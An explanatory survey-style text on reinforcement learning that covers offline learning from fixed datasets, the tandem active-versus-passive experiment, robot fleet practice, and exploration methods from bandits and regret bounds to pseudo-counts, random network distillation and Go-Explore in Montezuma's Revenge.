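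Pessimistic methods lower the value of actions with little evidence behind them. One approach subtracts a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, N. For example, with a penalty of 10/√N, an action valued at 40 from 100 records scores 39, and one valued at 43 from four records scores 38, so the agent picks the better-tested action. Counting records is impractical with continuous states, so other methods achieve a similar effect indirectly. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of all actions during training and raises the recorded ones back up. Implicit Q-learning never evaluates an unrecorded action. Batch-constrained Q-learning only allows actions that the recorded policy was reasonably likely to take.

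All three methods earned about 92 per cent in the pricing simulation, far more than the unprotected method but less than copying, because the recorded policy was already close to the best one. When a random generator made 90 per cent of the recorded choices, the batch-constrained method fell to 25.6 per cent because almost every action then counted as likely enough to allow.

Pessimism can't make up for missing data. The usual measure of coverage compares how often the best policy would meet each state and action with how often they occur in the dataset. If the best policy spends 10 per cent of its time on something that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, the ratio is 100, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the largest such ratio. The dataset only has to include what a good policy would do, not everything the machine could do. If it omits part of what a good policy would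 do, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the recorded policy. In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of choices in the task. A task with 20 two-way choices has over a million possible paths, and the data may have to include the one that leads to the reward.

Adding random actions to the recorded behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because they may not lead to the states a new policy would reach. In another simulation from the survey, a shop offers discounts to 40 customers in turn, and customers come to expect discounts as large as those the shop has been giving. The best of six candidate policies was never to discount. In a log of completely random discounts, customers' expectations settled at a middling level, but under the no-discount policy they were lower than almost all of those in the log 75 per cent of the time. Value estimates from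 that log had a rank correlation of −0.04 with the candidates' true values, no better than guessing. A log of the same size from seven different past policies raised the correlation to 0.70.

### The tandem experiment

The problem could still be the quality of ordinary datasets, in which case other learners might do well with the experience an agent collects for itself. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment that coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

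In the machine version, two agents of identical design learned 57 Atari games using double Q-learning with a neural network. The active agent played the game, and both it and the passive agent trained on the resulting data, in the same batches and the same order. Only their random starting weights differed. Training lasted 200 million steps, with regular tests in which each agent played by itself.

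The passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that were sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took but differed for the rest. When the active agent overrated an action it rarely took, it tried the action and corrected the estimate. The passive agent made mistakes about different actions, which the active agent had no reason to try, so the data rarely corrected them.

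A second version also removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained one agent normally, copied it, and froze the original's weights while it went on playing. The copy then trained on the data from the original's play. It started as a skilled player and was learning from its own former behaviour, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues then looked for the cause:

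- Bootstrapping made things worse but wasn't the root of the problem. Giving the passive agent the active agent's targets closed only a small part of the gap. Copies that learned from complete observed returns also collapsed, even though their predictions for the recorded actions became accurate.
- Too little training wasn't the reason either, since extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse.
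- Sharing the active agent's network and training only the final layer passively removed the gap.
- More random actions by the active agent helped, and so did a larger store of past data, though the larger store mostly delayed the decline.

The researchers concluded that the network generalises wrongly to actions that are rare in its data, and that acting lets an agent correct these errors as they arise. Unlike the deadly triad, this problem does not require bootstrapping. The passive agent's performance gap with the active agent shrank substantially when only 10 to 20 per cent of its training data came from its own play, and vanished at 50 per cent.

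The experiment tested value-based agents without pessimism, almost entirely in video games. It shows that good data aren't enough for that kind of learner, but not that offline learning must fail. An earlier study got strong results on the same games from a dataset 200 times as large as the tandem agents' usual store.

### What a dataset offers

A recording has practical advantages that often outweigh these problems. Training on it can't break the machine or injure anyone, which matters most where trial and error is unacceptable, as when a hospital chooses drug doses. Engineers can use the same recording to train and compare many policies, and they can inspect it beforehand, which helps them meet the data-quality rules for certification. A recording also gives the policy a strong start. Foster and colleagues point out that imitation removes the need for exploration and usually makes training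 more stable. Showing a robot how to grasp a cup is also easier than writing a reward that produces a good grasp.

Companies use offline reinforcement learning cautiously. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, which leaves robotics out of its review of deployments, found no confirmed case of a company letting conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning or a model-based offline method run a production system alone and without constraints. Meta trained its advertising bidder offline on about 1.2 billion logged steps, but the learner only tunes the parameters of an existing bidding rule. BCOOLER, a cooling controller tested in two commercial buildings, learned from operating logs and returned control to the existing system when it found no safe action. Its developers retrained it daily on all the data so far, so it was soon learning partly from its own decisions.

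### Demonstrations first, then practice

Robot developers increasingly combine fixed datasets with interaction. They start with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They train it on demonstrations by people operating the robot remotely, then let the robot practise.

The largest example is *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), in which two-armed robots learned five tabletop tasks. Its researchers came from Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and AgiBot, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026). Trained only on demonstrations, the robots succeeded in 36.3 per cent of trials on average. Human-gated DAgger, which adds human corrections, raised this to 81.0 per cent. The robots then practised without further demonstrations or corrections,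 and success rose to 97.3 per cent over 120 trials per task on two robots that had contributed no training data.

| Task | Robots practising | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

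The practice stage resembles reinforcement learning but isn't a standard form of it. People reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure, which amounts to a reward of 1 or 0. The program then trained the policy to copy the robots' own successful attempts. It trained more often on moments in those attempts that resembled the last few seconds before a failure.

The researchers also tried two reinforcement learning methods from the same starting policies. RLT, which learns online, averaged 85.0 per cent, and RECAP, which learns offline, averaged 85.8 per cent. The comparison favours the fleet method because RLT practised on a single robot and RECAP had only one round of improvement, but both received human corrections that the fleet method did not receive. On phone packaging, RECAP fell from 79.2 to 75.0 per cent.

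Practice that is too narrow can make performance worse. With only eight robots, the fleet method worsened stool assembly and phone packaging. With 16 robots, phone packaging reached 86.7 per cent, but only 64.2 per cent when the program sampled successes at random instead of matching them to failures.

Other work reports gains from reinforcement learning proper. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), average success on four real-robot tasks was 43.4 per cent after training on 40 to 200 demonstrations per task. It rose to 75.1 per cent after reinforcement learning with feedback from a learned model of the world. The benefit may be largest in unfamiliar situations, as the argument about compounding error suggests. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closely reproduced RL4VLA, a 2025 simulation study in which reinforcement learning raised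 success from about 78 to 94 per cent in familiar scenes. In scenes unlike the training ones, success was about 75 per cent with reinforcement learning and 55 per cent with supervised training.

The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder says that most robot laboratories still rely on imitation followed by DAgger. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he argues that people can't keep correcting robots for every new task, and that reinforcement learning will have to take over, mainly in simulators.

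Real robots can make only a limited number of attempts, so the choice of what to try matters. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a robot arm trained on 40 demonstrations per task practised with PPO for 128 attempts per task. Plain PPO brought modest gains but lowered performance on one task. When the robot also explored through its language prompts, performance improved on every task, and the average success rate was three times that of the policy trained on demonstrations alone.

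## Why is exploration hard?

A robot that can practise only a few hundred times still has to use some of those attempts on actions that look bad, because it has no other way to find out whether they are bad. Exploration (acting in order to learn) conflicts with exploitation (choosing the action that already looks best), even in a problem with a single state.

### The multi-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, called arms, each of which pays a random reward with its own fixed average. The name comes from slot machines. At every step the agent picks one arm and sees the reward, and its choice doesn't change what the arms pay later. William Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, in which the arms are treatments. Herbert Robbins gave it its general form in 1952.

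Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the usual measure of performance, which is the regret after T steps:

R = Tμ* − E[y₁ + y₂ + … + y_T]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, and the y terms are the rewards the agent received. Regret is how much reward the agent lost, on average, by not knowing the best arm from the start. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps losing reward at the same average rate.

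This can easily happen to a greedy agent, which tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the best average so far. Suppose arm A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and arm B 40 per cent. There is a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A fails on its first try and B succeeds. A's average is then zero, while B's can fall but never reach zero, so the agent never tries A again. If both first tries fail, the agent picks at random until one arm succeeds and then keeps that arm for ever. This adds almost 10 percentage points to the chance of settling on B. Together, these two cases reduce the agent's successes by about 500 on average over 10,000 tries, and by about 5,000 over 100,000.

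A greedy agent always picks the action it currently rates highest. Trying an overrated action corrects the agent's estimate of it, but the agent stops trying an underrated one, and more data doesn't help because all the new data are about the action it prefers. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that greedy agents can also get permanently stuck when the actions' rewards follow a known common structure.

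Even the best agent can't avoid regret altogether. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that, as T becomes large, regret must grow at least as fast as

log T × Σ (μ* − μₐ) / KL(a, *)

The sum runs over the inferior arms, and μₐ is the average reward of arm a. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily samples distinguish arm a's rewards from the best arm's. The theorem covers "consistent" rules, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T whichever arm is best. This excludes rules such as "always pick A", which has no regret if A is best but a great deal otherwise.

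In the example the divergence is 0.081, so the minimum regret is about 2.5 log T, or roughly 23 lost successes over 10,000 tries and 34 over a million. The agent has to try the worse arm about 114 times in the first case and 170 in the second. It can never stop checking completely, because the arm that looks worse may just have had an unlucky run. If B succeeded 59 per cent of the time, the agent would have to try it about 66,000 times in a million.

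Over a short period, checking other arms can lose more reward than the occasional wrong choice. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, gave every arm some imaginary successes at the start and then let the agent act greedily. With two imaginary successes in two imaginary tries, arm A would still score 2/3 after its first failure. B's score would drift down towards 0.4, so the agent would return to A. The agent can still settle on the wrong arm, but the probability of this falls exponentially as the number of imaginary successes grows. In simulations with a fixed number of steps, tuned versions of this rule matched or beat leading algorithms.

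### Twenty right choices in a row

In most control tasks, the agent must reach the state where the useful action is available before it can try that action, whereas in a bandit problem it can test any arm at any time.

Suppose an agent faces a chain of 20 steps with two actions at each step. One action moves it along the chain and the other makes it fall off, and the agent can see which has happened. It receives a reward of 1 if it makes all 20 choices correctly and nothing otherwise. Then it starts again.

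Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each step the agent must choose the correct one of two actions. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or on average once in 1,048,576 episodes. At one minute per episode, one success would take about two years of continuous practice. Adding ten more steps would multiply that time by 1,024.

An agent that plans to reach rarely visited states needs at most 20 episodes. In each episode, it repeats the actions it knows to be right to reach the end of the known part of the chain, then tries an action there. Whether it moves on or drops off, it learns which action is right, so the known part grows by at least one step per episode. If the outcomes were partly random, the agent would have to repeat each test, but the number of episodes would still grow only polynomially with the length of the chain.

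Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, analyse a harsher version. A diver sinks one row of a grid at each step and can reach a chest on the sea floor only by moving right every time. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the chest is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb. The results below are for a grid with 20 rows.

| How the agent explores | Expected episodes to learn the best policy |
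|---|---|
| Always takes the action that looks best | May never learn |
| Experiments only to gain immediate information | May never learn |
| Adds random actions | About a million or more |
| Assumes treasure until it has seen the chest | At most 20 |

Dithering adds random actions to an otherwise greedy policy. The most common form, ε-greedy, acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Dithering fails when reward comes only after 20 unusual choices in a row, because it makes each choice independently. An agent that gets halfway by luck has earned no reward, so it is no more likely to go the same way in the next episode.

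The penalty for moving right makes this worse, because it can teach the agent to prefer the wrong action at every step. With ε = 0.1, such an agent picks the correct action with probability 0.05, and its chance of doing so 20 times in a row is about 1 in 10²⁶. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) proves for a similar chain that the regret from dithering grows exponentially with the number of states, even when the agent uses a linear approximation of the value function instead of a table.

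An agent that experiments only for immediate information also fails. Once it knows which action moves the diver right from the first cell, repeating that action reduces its reward and gives it no new information on that step. Osband and colleagues use the term "deep exploration" for methods that also consider where an action leads and what the agent could learn from there. Such a method may accept a loss on each of 19 steps because the agent will learn something on the twentieth.

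Many successful systems still rely on dithering. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) explain that a few random actions only have to lead the agent to a better policy than its current one, not to the best policy. If each correct step on the chain earned a small reward, a dithering agent could learn the steps one at a time.

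### How many episodes a task may need

For Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, theorists have worked out how regret depends on the size of the problem. Regret here is the total shortfall against the best policy over all episodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm whose regret, leaving out logarithmic factors, is at most of the order of

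min{√(SAH³K), HK}

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and K is the number of episodes the agent has trained for.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so an agent's total shortfall cannot exceed HK. The square root means that the average shortfall per episode shrinks as the agent practises. Finding a policy within ε of the best, where ε is now a difference in return, takes about SAH³/ε² episodes. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of episodes, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by eight. On the chain, by contrast, doubling the length squares the number of episodes that random action needs.

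A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better on every problem of a given size. Large state spaces are therefore hard to explore, because the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of states, S. For example, if engineers divide the angle and speed of each of a robot's six joints into ten levels, the robot has 10¹² states. At 50 steps a second, it would need more than 600 years to visit each state once.

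Practical methods must assume some structure, usually that similar states have similar values, and use a neural network to generalise between them. Exploration methods with strong guarantees are hard to combine with such networks. Dann and colleagues noted in 2022 that the methods known at the time needed optimisation or sampling steps that nobody could do efficiently. This is one reason developers keep using dithering.

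The bound also describes the hardest problem of a given size, and real problems are often much easier. The pole-balancing task has 162 regions and two actions. For a task of that size, with 100-step episodes and a permitted shortfall of 1, the formula gives about 324 million episodes, but the pole-balancing agent typically needed about 70 attempts.

### Rare and misleading rewards

A reward is sparse if the agent receives it only after many correct actions. For example, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, describe a household robot that earns a reward only when it reaches the coffee machine. They also tested a simulated robot arm with nine joints, which had to pick up an object and put it on a particular one of four shelves. PPO trained for a billion frames without encountering a reward, while their own exploration method found ways to reach all four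 shelves. If every return is zero, no action looks better than usual, so PPO has no basis for improving its policy.

Designers often respond by rewarding progress, for example by paying the robot for getting closer to the machine. The agent then gets feedback at every step, but the feedback can mislead it. A robot that always reduces the straight-line distance may end up in a dead end with the coffee machine on the other side of the wall. To get out, it has to accept lower rewards for a while. (Designers who add such rewards also risk reward hacking, which is a separate problem because there the high-scoring behaviour is not what they wanted.)

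*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated hallway with a goal worth at most 0.1 near the start and one worth 1.0 at the far end. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) found the near goal and got stuck there because its entropy bonus was not enough to get the agent down the hallway.

The discount factor can produce the same behaviour for a different reason. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1.0 that lies 230 steps beyond a reward of 0.1 is worth slightly less than the nearer reward. Stopping at the nearer reward then gives the higher discounted return, and more exploration would not change that.

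In the game DeceptiCoins, from *Superstition in the Network* (2019), the agent chooses between two paths and can't turn back. One path has coins near the entrance, and the other has more coins further along. The agent learned the better path on two very small levels, but the third level was too hard for it.

### Actions with no way back

The agent in DeceptiCoins could start a new game, but a real machine may not be able to start over, and most of the theory doesn't cover this case. For tasks without episodes, *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists a regret bound for the UCRL2 algorithm. The bound grows in proportion to the environment's diameter, D, which is the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the agent can enter a state and never leave it, D is infinite and the bound guarantees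 nothing.

A three-state example in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) shows that no algorithm can reliably avoid irreversible mistakes if it must learn by acting. From the starting state, one action leads to "heaven", which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to "hell", which gives none. The agent can't leave either state, so it learns which action was right only after it can no longer use the information. If it starts with no information about which action is which, its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2, whatever algorithm it uses.

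Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error. Some papers reset the agent periodically, and others assume that it can always get back to any state. Others make the assumption less obviously, by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent stuck in a permanently bad state performs perfectly, because no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues avoid the assumption by letting the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations.

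*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also gives negative results for agents that may meet states they can't leave. These results apply to any agent that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A control engineer usually knows much more about the environment, such as which temperatures would damage a furnace, and can restrict the agent's actions before training starts.

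### States the agent can't see

The planning agent did well on the 20-step chain because it could see when it had dropped off. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that hides this information. At every step the agent is in either a good or a bad state, but the two look identical until the end. One wrong action moves it to the bad state for the rest of the episode.

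After a failure, the agent can infer only that at least one of its choices was wrong, so its best option is to try whole sequences one after another. With 20 binary choices, that takes about 524,000 episodes on average, even if it never repeats a sequence. Planning no longer helps because the agent can't measure its progress.

Sensors on real machines usually provide some information about the hidden state. Liu and colleagues proved that if the observations differ enough between hidden states, an agent can learn a near-optimal policy in a polynomial number of episodes. Their method also works when an agent needs several observations in a row to infer the hidden state, such as a series of angle readings to infer a joint's speed. In the worst case, however, the number of episodes any method needs grows exponentially with the number of observations required. Their result covers only the amount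 of experience needed, and the calculations remain too slow for large problems.

### What a failed trial costs

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2021) report in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even relatively simple tasks usually take millions of interactions with the environment. They point out that Agent57, the first program to beat the average human player on all 57 games of the Atari benchmark, needed several orders of magnitude more interactions than a person does. Developers can accept such numbers in a simulator, where they can run many copies at once and a failed trial uses computing time but damages nothing.

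A physical machine runs in real time and wears out. The four-legged robot that learned to walk with SAC took about 18 seconds per episode. At that rate, the million episodes that random action needs on the 20-step chain would take about seven months, even with no stops for repairs.

When an agent's actions affect people, exploration can harm them or make them lose interest. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses HeartSteps, a phone-based system that encourages people to be more active. Such an agent might send suggestions at different times to find out when they work, but people who receive too many badly timed messages may delete the app, and the agent then gets no more data from them. Records from earlier users help only partly, because new users may respond differently.

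Gazi and colleagues also warn that an algorithm with a good regret guarantee can perform very poorly at the start, when it has little data. The guarantee covers total regret over the whole run, so later successes can offset early failures. In a clinical trial, the early failures are patients who received the worse treatment, and better results for later patients don't help them.

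## Which exploration methods work, and where do they stop working?

Some exploration methods add randomness without accounting for what the agent doesn't know. Others estimate which actions or places the agent knows least about and steer it toward them.

### Random actions

An ε-greedy agent spreads its random choices evenly over all actions, including those with very low estimated values. Boltzmann exploration chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is a temperature. With three actions valued at 10, 9 and 0, a Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 picks the worst action about once in 30,000 steps, compared with once in 30 for an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1. SAC's entropy bonus pushes its policy towards the same formula, and developers often add an entropy term to PPO as well.

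Boltzmann exploration can't distinguish a bad action from an underrated one. If the third action is really worth 20 and its estimate of 0 came from one unlucky try, the agent will need about 30,000 visits to that state to find out.

Random choices also tend to cancel out when the agent makes them many times a second, so a robot that picks a new random torque at every step mostly trembles. It moves further if it holds each random action for longer. In their Atari experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues had the agent repeat its previous action 95 per cent of the time, so a random action lasted about 20 steps on average.

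### Optimism

An optimistic agent treats each action as though it were as good as the evidence still allows. Yang and colleagues give the upper-confidence rule for bandits, which picks the arm with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + √(−ln k / 2N(a))

Q(a) is the arm's average reward so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried it, and k is a small probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an arm's true average exceeds its observed average by more than u is at most e^(−2N(a)u²). Setting this bound equal to k and solving for u gives u = √(−ln k / (2N(a))).

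This rule rescues the greedy agent that gave up on the better arm after one failure. With k = 0.05, the bonus is 1.22/√N. Arm A has failed once, arm B has succeeded once, and B's next two tries fail:

| A's successes | B's successes | A's score | B's score | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.22 | 2.22 | B |
| 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1.22 | 1.37 | B |
| 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1.22 | 1.04 | A |

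Most versions shrink k as the total number of tries grows, so a neglected arm's bonus slowly rises and the agent never completely stops trying it.

In a task with many states, the agent can add a similar bonus to the reward in the Bellman equation. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a bonus of β/√N(s, a), where β sets its strength. The bonus spreads backward through the value estimates as a reward does. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 that is 20 steps away adds 0.82 to the value of the current state, which can lead the agent to take 19 unrewarded steps to reach it.

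### Acting on a sampled belief

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over how good each action might be. At each step, the agent draws one value per action from these distributions and takes the action with the highest draw. If the agent has two actions, A and B, and initially treats every success rate as equally likely, then after A fails once and B succeeds once, it still has a one in six chance of picking A next. It picks A less often as evidence against A builds up.

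In longer tasks, the agent samples a value function at random and follows it for a whole episode, so its unusual choices are consistent with one another. Bootstrapped DQN approximates this by training several value estimates in parallel and following one per episode, but the estimates can lose their variety. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bootstrapped DQN stopped improving earlier than the other agents in two Atari games, which suggests that it was exploring less. A method that turned an ensemble's errors into a bonus did better in all six games tested.

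### Counting visits in Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers have measured progress in exploration largely by one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The player moves through a level of 24 rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps that kill on contact. Reaching the first key takes about 70 correct decisions. An agent acting at random reaches it once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. An average human scores 4,753.

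In 2015, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* compared ε-greedy, Boltzmann exploration, Thompson sampling and an early curiosity bonus, and all four scored zero.

Visit counts were no help at that stage, because the agent sees images and almost never sees exactly the same one twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, and compared its estimate just before learning from a screen (ρ) with its estimate just after (ρ′). If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving for N gives

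N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more viewing raises the probability the model assigns to a screen from 1 to 1.98 per cent, the pseudo-count is 1. If the probability rises only to 1.0099 per cent, the pseudo-count is 100, because another viewing of a familiar screen hardly changes the model. Similar screens share counts.

The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the screen's pseudo-count, so a completely new screen earned 0.5 and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earned 0.005. Within 50 million frames the agent could consistently get through 15 rooms, and one run scored 6,600.

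### Prediction errors and the noisy television

Another way to measure novelty is to train a network to predict what will happen next and reward the agent for the network's errors. The errors are large in unfamiliar places and shrink as the network learns.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails when something stays unpredictable no matter how often the agent sees it. The standard thought experiment is a television showing random static. The prediction error never falls, so the agent can collect the bonus forever by watching.

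Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, saw the same failure in Montezuma's Revenge. Their version of the game used sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, to prevent agents from succeeding by memorising a sequence. So an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. An agent that earned bonuses for prediction errors went back and forth between two rooms and scored only 400.

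Random network distillation (RND) changes what the network has to predict:

1. The program creates a target network with random weights and never trains it. The network turns each screen into a list of numbers.
2. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent visits.
3. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. If the target gives 0.3 and −0.7 and the predictor gives 0.1 and −0.2, the bonus is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29.

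In random network distillation (RND), the target network's output depends only on the current screen, so an uncertain next step no longer causes prediction error. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for PPO without an exploration bonus. One RND run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. Even without game rewards, RND agents found more than half the rooms.

RND can still rate random images as new for a long time, since each frame of static differs from the last. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the bonus also fades as the predictor improves, whether or not the agent has finished exploring. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards learning progress, which is how much the predictions have improved. Static yields no learning progress because prediction errors on it never fall. Its agent was making headway in Montezuma's Revenge within 20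 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

Burda and colleagues also found that RND handles short-term choices but not long-term plans. To finish the first level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, but it nearly always used them on earlier doors for an immediate reward. Once it had collected the rewards it could reach reliably, it often kept jumping over a moving skull, a habit that would be alarming in a physical machine. It may do this because close escapes are rare in its experience and so keep earning a bonus.

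### Return first, then explore

Ecoffet and colleagues attribute many failures of bonus methods to two problems. In detachment, the agent uses up the bonus on the way to a promising area, leaves, and then has no incentive to go back. In derailment, the agent tries to go back, but its own random actions knock it off course. Go-Explore, which first appeared in *Go-Explore* (2019), avoids both by keeping an archive of places it has reached:

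1. The program picks a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It returns there without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. It takes 100 mostly repeated random actions.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, and replaces the stored route to a known place if it has found a better one.

A "place" is a group of similar screens, which the program forms by shrinking the image until small differences disappear.

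The search produces a list of actions that may fail as soon as anything changes. A second phase therefore trains a policy with sticky actions switched on. Training starts the agent near the end of a successful route and moves the starting point backward as the agent improves.

Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points. When the researchers defined places by room, position, level and keys held, it averaged 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. It also worked on the simulated robot arm task where PPO had failed, putting the object on the right shelf in 99 per cent of trials. A count-based bonus using the same definition of places as Go-Explore found no reward on the arm task, even with 50 times as much experience.

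*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) drops the archive. The program runs many copies of the game in parallel, taking random actions in each. When a copy loses a life, the program restarts it from the state of the highest-scoring copy, breaking ties in favor of the copy whose screen RND rates as least familiar. A policy trained on the best routes then averaged 196,312 points.

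*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that uses only one copy of the game and restores no saved states. Wayfarer learns ten options, which are skills lasting several steps that it can choose like single actions. It looks for features of its experience that change slowly, such as which part of the map it is in, and trains each option to increase or decrease one feature. In the game Private Eye, one option run without interruption reached a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to find step by step.

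| Year | Method | Score in Montezuma's Revenge | Special help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Random actions, Thompson sampling, early curiosity bonus | 0 | None |
| 2016 | Pseudo-counts | 6,600 (one run) | None |
| 2018 | RND | 8,152 | None |
| 2020 | Go-Explore | 43,791 | Restores saved states |
| 2020 | Go-Explore with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | Restores saved states, knows rooms and keys |
| 2026 | Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | Restores saved states |
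| 2026 | Wayfarer | 5,108 (median) | None |

Test conditions and training lengths varied, so only large differences mean much. In Pitfall, an even harder game, Lintunen and Machado know of no agent that has scored above zero while learning from a single copy of the game. Mhammedi and Cohan's method averaged 101,972.

### Results on other games

Success in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't reliably carry over to other games. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues pointed out that new exploration bonuses usually came with stronger learning algorithms or longer training. They tested several bonuses separately on the same agent, an improved DQN called Rainbow, tuning each one on Montezuma's Revenge and training for 200 million frames.

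In that game the bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy, and the pseudo-counts of 2016 did as well as any newer method, scoring about 5,000 points. In the other five hard-exploration games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. In the easier games they often made the agent worse, and pseudo-counts did so in all but one. The study covered about ten games, and its version of RND left out some techniques that had mattered in the original.

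A bonus can hurt performance because it changes what the agent is maximising. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) found that a weaker bonus raised the average score across 57 games considerably and lowered scores only slightly in the hard-exploration games. Later bonuses have done better on hard games as a group. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports above-human scores in all eight hard games it tested, though without sticky actions.

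The trade-off remains. Wayfarer scored 5,168 in Beam Rider, where plain Rainbow scored 17,143 under somewhat easier conditions. Wayfarer also did worse than random play in Skiing.

### What control engineers do instead

Developers of robot controllers mostly leave the agent with simple random noise and make the task easier to explore.

**Parallel simulation.** On the 20-step chain, random action needs about a million episodes per success. With 4,096 simulated copies running in parallel, each runs about 256 episodes, which takes just over four hours at a minute per episode. Ten more steps would raise the wait to about six months, because the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the copies only divide the time by a fixed number. More copies can also improve learning. RND scored an average of 10,070 in Montezuma's Revenge with 1,024 copies and 7,570 with 32, though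 the larger run also used ten times as many frames.

**Starting states and curricula.** An agent that starts one step from the end of the chain finds the reward by chance half the time. Once it has learned that step, it can start two steps from the end, and so on. Each new step takes about two episodes, so the whole chain takes about 40. More generally, a curriculum orders tasks from easy to hard. A walking robot might begin on flat ground and move to rubble as it improves.

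A policy first trained on **demonstrations**, like those of the tabletop robots, already succeeds some of the time, so it doesn't have to search for its first reward.

Extra rewards and restricted movement can make exploration easier. Mhammedi and Cohan tested a simulated hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball. During the search, they gave it one extra reward for first touching the handle, hammer or ball. The final policies, which were trained without that reward and used only camera images, succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of trials. Extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they take a particular form, which a later section covers. Ecoffet and colleagues note that roboticists often limit an arm's range of motion to positions that make grasping more likely.

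### Solved, or handed to the designer?

These aids mostly shift the work of exploration to the designer. Giving Go-Explore information about rooms, levels and keys multiplied its score by about 40. *TopoExplore* (2026) reads the same facts from the game's memory and finds doors with a colour detector set by hand. Mhammedi and Cohan avoid most game-specific knowledge, but they still had to decide what counts as failure. They also added a rule to stop their search from exploiting a bug it had found in the game.

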